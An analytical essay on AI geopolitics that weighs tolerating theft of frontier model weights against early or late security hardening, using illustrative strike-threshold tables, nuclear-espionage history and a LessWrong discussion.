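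The Soviet Union is the best-known example of a state that used stolen secrets to develop a new weapon. It didn't attack the United States during the American nuclear monopoly, and the United States didn't attack when the monopoly ended in 1949. This seems to support the critics of hardening, but the Soviet Union had no good way to strike American territory in the late 1940s. The United States had also underestimated the Soviet spies, so it never faced the decision that an American president would face after learning that weights had been stolen.

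Pakistan's bomb also began with theft. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands and took them home to Pakistan. India reportedly considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant but never did. Khan's network later sold the technology to others, including Iran, whose first centrifuges at Natanz were based on the stolen designs. Iran's nuclear program was later sabotaged and bombed.

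Khan had taken the designs from the Netherlands, which attacked neither country. The attacks came from states that feared what the technology would let Iran do. So if China stole an American model and let it spread, the resulting conflict might involve a third country, such as one that China's rivals thought less able than China to hit back. A calculation that includes only the leader and the laggard would leave out this possibility.

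A better test of theft would use two versions of a scenario like Two Moonshots. In one, the players would learn that China had copied the American company's weights, and in the other, that the theft had failed. Other groups would play the Chinese leadership in both versions, since the critics' main claim is about how a shut-out laggard would behave. If successful theft lowered the share of games with an attack from 50% to 30%, researchers would need about 90 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. An organisation that has already run hundreds of simulations could probably manage that. However, players may take risks in an imaginary war that they wouldn't take in a real one.

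## Comparing tolerated theft, early hardening and late hardening

The laggard and the leader react to theft in opposite ways, so a policy prevents attacks only if it gives both reason not to strike. In the earlier examples, the laggard strikes if its chance of being dominated, *d*, exceeds 0.4, and the leader strikes if its chance of being overtaken and dominated, *e*, exceeds 0.25. The table applies both tests. The last row assumes that the leader reliably punishes sabotage, which doubles the laggard's cost of striking to 0.4.

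| Situation | *d* | *e* | Laggard's gain and cost | Leader's gain and cost | Who strikes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure weights | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.03, 0.15 | Only the laggard |
| Theft narrows the lead modestly | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.15, 0.20 | 0.12, 0.15 | Neither |
| Theft brings near-parity | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.21, 0.15 | Only the leader |
| Both sides fear the worst | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.23, 0.20 | 0.18, 0.15 | Both |
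| Secure weights, and the leader punishes sabotage | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.03, 0.15 | Neither |

These illustrative numbers show how the two fears interact. They don't estimate how likely a war is, and other plausible numbers would change who strikes.

Critics of hardening mostly compare secure weights with a modest theft. They can point to a war game about a race to superintelligence, cited by Katzke and Futerman, in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Supporters of hardening more often have in mind a theft that brings the thief close to parity. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* warns that stolen internal models could speed up China's AI research and bring it long-term technological parity with the United States. It also expects the Chinese military to use whatever China steals, for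 example to find unknown software flaws. An American president who believed this would have a high *e*. So the two camps may disagree mainly about how much a thief would gain, and less about how states behave.

In the fourth row, the two governments again disagree about the thief's chances. The row's values follow if the laggard thinks its spies have a 38% chance of stealing the decisive model in time and the leader thinks those spies have an 83% chance. Each government is pessimistic about its own position, as is normal in war planning.

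### The leads that calm both sides

Theft keeps both sides from striking only if it leaves the leader's lead within a certain range. Suppose that secure weights mean a lead of 12 months, a modest theft leaves three months and near-parity means no lead. If we interpolate linearly between the values in the table, *d* rises from 0.2 with no lead to 0.6 at 12 months, passing 0.4 at six months. *e* falls from 0.35 with no lead to 0.2 at three months, passing 0.25 at two months. So neither side strikes if the lead is between two and six months.

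Whether a theft falls within that band depends on which model the thief gets. Suppose the leader's best private model is eight months ahead of the laggard, its public model is four months ahead, and the thief needs a month to get a copy working.

| What the laggard steals | Lead afterwards | *d* | *e* | Who strikes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 months | 0.47 | 0.12 | Only the laggard |
| The public model | 5 months | 0.37 | 0.17 | Neither |
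| The private model | 1 month | 0.23 | 0.30 | Only the leader |

In this example, peace depends on the laggard stealing the public model, which is the worse of the two, but its spies would prefer the private one. The leader can't steer them towards the public model unless it protects the private one much more strongly, which is already a form of hardening.

Nobody could aim for the band very accurately. Axios calls China's progress towards frontier models one of the biggest unknowns in AI security, and the published estimates of the gap run from about three months to ten, a range wider than the band. *Against racing to AGI* notes that operations less ambitious than stealing weights could also take away a substantial part of a lead. A theft of weights that would have left a lead of three months might leave one month if the spies had already copied the leader's training methods.

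The lead also keeps changing after a theft. If the leader's extra chips widen it by half a month every month, a five-month lead grows to six months and leaves the band after two months. The laggard would then have to steal again, and the result would again depend on what its spies could steal.

The band might not exist. If the leader lost 0.09 by striking instead of 0.15, it would strike at any *e* above 0.15, which in this example means any lead shorter than six months. The laggard strikes at any lead longer than six months, so there would be no band in which neither strikes. The leader would lose even less by covert sabotage. With the earlier figures for a cyberattack, a 30% chance of success and a loss of 0.03 to the attacker, the leader would attack whenever its lead was shorter than nine months. So tolerated theft could at best prevent open attacks, and the two governments might keep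 sabotaging each other covertly.

### How punishment widens the band

A leader that reliably punishes sabotage can hold a longer lead without being attacked. If the laggard expects to lose 0.4 by striking, it holds back unless *d* exceeds 0.8, which takes a lead of 18 months if *d* keeps rising at the same rate. Neither side would then strike at any lead between two and 18 months. A leader with secure weights can easily stay within that range, because security keeps the laggard from getting close and the threat of punishment keeps it from attacking.

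*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formal version of this for a nuclear standoff. A state strikes first only if what it has at stake exceeds

*threshold* = (*f* + (1 − *s*) × *R*) / *s*

where *f* is the fixed cost of attacking, *s* is the chance that the attack succeeds and *R* is the damage from retaliation if it fails. With *f* at 0.1, *s* at 0.5 and *R* at 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, the same as the laggard's. Tripling *R* to 0.6 doubles the threshold to 0.8.

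The formula assumes that a successful first strike destroys the victim's ability to retaliate. An attack on datacentres would leave the victim's missiles in place, so a laggard would expect retaliation even if its attack succeeded, and its threshold would be higher than the formula gives. In the paper's AGI race, no threat of retaliation holds players back, because waiting doesn't make them any safer. A leader can therefore use threats to stop a rival from attacking but not from racing. The leader may also keep racing, and its lead may then grow until threats are no longer enough to prevent an attack.

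Fear of retaliation might restrain the leader too. If it raised the leader's cost of striking from 0.15 to 0.3, the leader would tolerate an *e* of up to 0.5 and would not strike even at near-parity. The threat of punishment could therefore prevent attacks under tolerated theft as well as under hardening, which is a fair point in favour of tolerating theft. But the leader can choose to improve its own ability to punish, whereas it can't count on the laggard's ability and would hardly want to help build it.

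The United States doesn't yet have a settled policy for punishing attacks on its AI projects. *AI Security Priorities* calls for a national deterrence strategy, which it says would fill a significant gap. The last row of the first table therefore describes a goal, not the situation in 2026. It also leaves out slow, quiet sabotage that investigators might never trace.

### Theft before hardening, or hardening before theft

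The comparison so far treats security as something a leader either has or lacks. On the online forum LessWrong, a commenter on tlevin's post about AI transparency and security objected to that framing and wrote that the important question is when extreme security arrives.

The commenter imagines a laboratory with weak security that builds a model able to speed up AI research perhaps tenfold. The laboratory builds it mainly to make money, so the risk of theft doesn't deter it. China steals the model immediately, and the American government secures the laboratory soon afterwards. Later models are safe from theft, but China's research is now much faster, so the United States races to build AI far smarter than people to stay ahead. If extreme security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a stronger position in negotiations. The commenter thinks this would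 probably delay the most dangerous systems for longer.

The strike conditions make the danger of this sequence clearer. If the laggard has half the leader's chips and, as in the earlier example of a fivefold speed-up, benefits from the stolen model in proportion to its chips, it works at 5.5 times normal speed while the leader works at 10 times. Even if the theft closes the gap completely, the gap reopens by 4.5 months of ordinary research every month. Without the theft, the laggard starts five such months behind and keeps working at normal speed.

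| Path | Gap at the start | Monthly growth | When the leader would strike | When the laggard would strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated theft, with a new theft every month | None | 4.5 months, until the next theft | First 13 days after each theft | Never |
| Late hardening, after one theft | None | 4.5 months | First 13 days | After 40 days |
| Early hardening, leader at full speed | 5 months | 9 months | Never | After about 3 days |
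| Early hardening, leader at normal speed | 5 months | None | Never | Never |

Late hardening gives first the leader and then the laggard a reason to attack. Just after the theft, the laggard has the leader's best model, and the leader may want to strike before the laggard gets any further. Once the leader has secured its next models and pulled ahead, the laggard has the fears that the theft was supposed to remove. The exact days mean little, because one government would not plan and cancel a war and its rival then plan another, all within six weeks. But a laggard that could see the gap reopening would start preparing before the gap became dangerous.

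Early hardening isn't safe by itself either, because a leader that secures its weights and then races at full speed frightens the laggard within days. Reliable punishment would delay this to about six weeks, when the gap would pass 18 months. But early hardening does give the leader control over the gap. It can use the new model for safety research, medicine or business, keep developing new models at the normal pace, and still stay ahead. After a theft, a leader that wanted to hold the gap steady would have to keep up with a laggard working at 5.5 times normal speed, so both would be racing even if neither wanted to.

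The laggard has no guarantee that a leader with secure weights would slow down. The commenter conceded that the case for security is better if one expects the American government to be rational and to have reasonably good aims. Someone who expects that government to use a secure lead to dominate everyone else has little reason to want the lead secure.

Another objection to hardening in advance is that a leader that hasn't prepared might have to stop work to install strong security, which would slow the race. The commenter doubted that this would happen, especially if progress was fast, and thought the pause would come at the wrong time anyway, since a pause is more useful once researchers have a very capable model to work with. The example supports that doubt, because a leader that stopped for two months after the theft while the laggard continued at 5.5 times normal speed would end up 11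 months behind. A leader that feared this would probably keep working and accept weaker security, or sabotage the laggard to gain time.

A tenfold speed-up is also a lot to assume. If the model did only the work of ten times as many researchers, progress would speed up less than tenfold, because experiments would still have to wait for chips. The gap would then open more slowly, giving both governments longer to react. The order of events would still matter for the same reasons, though less urgently.

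### How early is early enough

Hardening takes years, so a leader has to begin well before it can tell that a dangerous model is coming. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that moving the supply chains for datacentre components to the United States would take years that the country may not have. Taiwan makes and packages most AI chips. A project built with today's components might therefore give China hidden access from the start.

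AI companies also have less experience of resisting espionage than its older targets. Lohn (2026), in *Andrew Lohn Testimony*, told a congressional commission on China that many American AI developers are relative upstarts with little experience of sophisticated spies. Their business often depends on giving access to enormous numbers of customers, whereas a weapons laboratory can restrict access without losing revenue.

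Training methods need protection even earlier than weights. *Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, argues that the theft of an old model hardly matters, so weights need the strongest protection only by the time a company trains AGI. Researchers work out the methods for building AGI years beforehand, and a rival that copies those methods can build its own model later. According to the essay, spies barely needed an operation to get the methods, because researchers discussed them at parties in San Francisco.

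If the essay is right, a leader could secure its weights on schedule and still not have a long lead, because the laggard might already know enough to train a similar model once it had the chips. The lead would then be closer to the middle of the range. That might even make the laggard less alarmed, though the leader would be wrong to infer from its security that its lead was long.

### The danger while the door is closing

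Early hardening is risky while the leader is visibly improving its security but hasn't finished, because a rival can still steal or sabotage and knows that it may soon be unable to do either.

Announcing tighter security in advance may lead to earlier theft. Spies who expect only one chance, as Banerjee suggests they might, would normally wait for a better model. Suppose that stealing today's model would reduce the laggard's *d* by 0.1, and stealing next year's would reduce it by 0.4. If its spies have a 75% chance of success in either year, waiting would reduce *d* by an expected 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30, compared with 0.075 for stealing now. If the leader then announces security that will cut next year's chance to 10%, the expected reduction from waiting falls to 0.04, and the laggard steals now. The leader loses a model it might otherwise have kept, though probably the less valuable of the two.

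The incentive to strike is more worrying. The hardening keeps out saboteurs as well as thieves. Suppose it will reduce a strike's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.2.

| Stage of the hardening | Chance of success | *d* | Gain | Cost | Does the laggard strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.20 | No |
| Under way, with the decisive model close | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Yes |
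| Under way, with the decisive model far off | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | No |

The laggard has no reason to attack once the leader has finished hardening, but it may attack while the work is under way. This is a form of the commitment problem that makes declining states fight early, except that the laggard is losing its ability to interfere rather than its military strength. The risk is much lower when the decisive model still seems far off, because the laggard can hope to catch up by itself, find another way to get access or negotiate, and attacking a nuclear power over security upgrades would look absurd. A leader that is going to harden is therefore better off hardening while the stakes still seem low.

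A leader could also avoid giving its rival an obvious last chance. Delaney notes that a country might increase its computing power in small steps so that a rival never sees a clear moment to intervene. It could improve security in the same way, one site or group of employees at a time. This would work less well late in the race, when there might be time for only one large change. Even a gradual programme would involve new buildings and stricter vetting, which a competent spy agency would notice.

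Announcing the plan years ahead also gives attackers years to prepare. Defences at RAND's level 5 have to withstand roughly 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to a billion dollars. A state can begin such an operation before those defences exist, and perhaps leave hidden access in the hardware. If that access survived, the laggard would be less frightened than the leader intended, and the leader would overestimate its own security.

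### A promise to leave the door open

The laggard can foresee that the leader might break a promise never to harden. If the laggard could trust that promise, it would expect to steal the decisive model and wouldn't worry about losing the chance. But the promise would be least reliable when the laggard most needed it, after the leader had built a model that transforms AI research. Before then, the leader loses little by tolerating weak security. Afterwards, tolerating it could raise *e* from 0.05 to 0.35, and nobody could stop the leader from hardening.

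The government couldn't easily commit the companies to tolerating theft either. Each company has its own reasons to protect its models, and one frightening theft might persuade it to do so regardless of what the government had said. It is also hard to imagine an American president telling voters that China is allowed to steal the country's most valuable technology. The 2015 agreement between the two governments on economic espionage was meant to limit theft.

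Tolerated theft is therefore likely to turn into late hardening. A leader may tolerate theft for years, while stolen models make little difference, and then rush to stop it once those models matter. This is a bigger problem for the policy than any doubt about how theft affects the laggard's feelings, because the calming effect depends on access that the laggard has good reason to expect to lose.

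Another participant in the LessWrong exchange disputes that hardening is inevitable. This person thinks that keeping a frontier model from a determined state would be an unprecedented achievement in computer security, and doesn't expect anyone to manage it. Attackers have a large advantage when a system needs the internet or when thousands of people have access, and both will probably be true of commercial models. If that is right, the laggard can rely on its spies even without a promise to tolerate theft. But the leader may still try to harden, and a rival unsure whether the attempt will succeed would have some of the same incentives as one that knows it will.

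### Letting a rival see a model it can't steal

A leader that hardens early could try to reassure the laggard by letting it examine models without copying them. Someone in the exchange proposed giving all the major powers limited access over the internet. The objection, again, was that the laggard couldn't be sure it was seeing the leader's best model at full strength. Another suggestion was that OpenMined, an organisation that builds tools for outside access to AI systems, might solve this, but it would have to avoid giving away the secrets the leader was trying to protect.

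Good security could make openness easier, though. In the post that began the exchange, tlevin argues that the public and scientists should know about any model that could lead, within about a year, to AI much more capable than people. But tlevin accepts that a company with terrible security would have good reasons not to announce a model that could do 99% of the work of training its successor. After an announcement, every spy agency would know where to look. A company with secure weights could announce the same model at much less risk, so a leader that hardens early can safely tell its rival more than a leader that hasn't hardened at all.

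How much the laggard would need to see depends on what it would lose by trusting the leader wrongly. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but neither wants to be the only one to hold back. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is better when

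10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*)

which is true whenever *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. A fairly poor view of the leader's models would be enough. But if being left behind were as bad as −20, because it meant domination, *p* would have to be above 72%. A laggard that feared a decisive advantage would therefore want something close to proof.

A small increase in transparency could at first make a race harder to stop. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) describes a model of racing firms in which each can stop without waiting for the other. If a firm can quickly detect that its rival has stopped, it can wait for confirmation before stopping itself, and if both wait, neither stops. When trust is moderate, faster detection can first eliminate an outcome in which both stop early, and restore it only once detection is fast enough. By that logic, occasional access to a model that might not be the leader's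 best could encourage a rival to keep racing while it looked for better evidence. Continuous monitoring by inspectors inside the project would be more likely to persuade it to stop.
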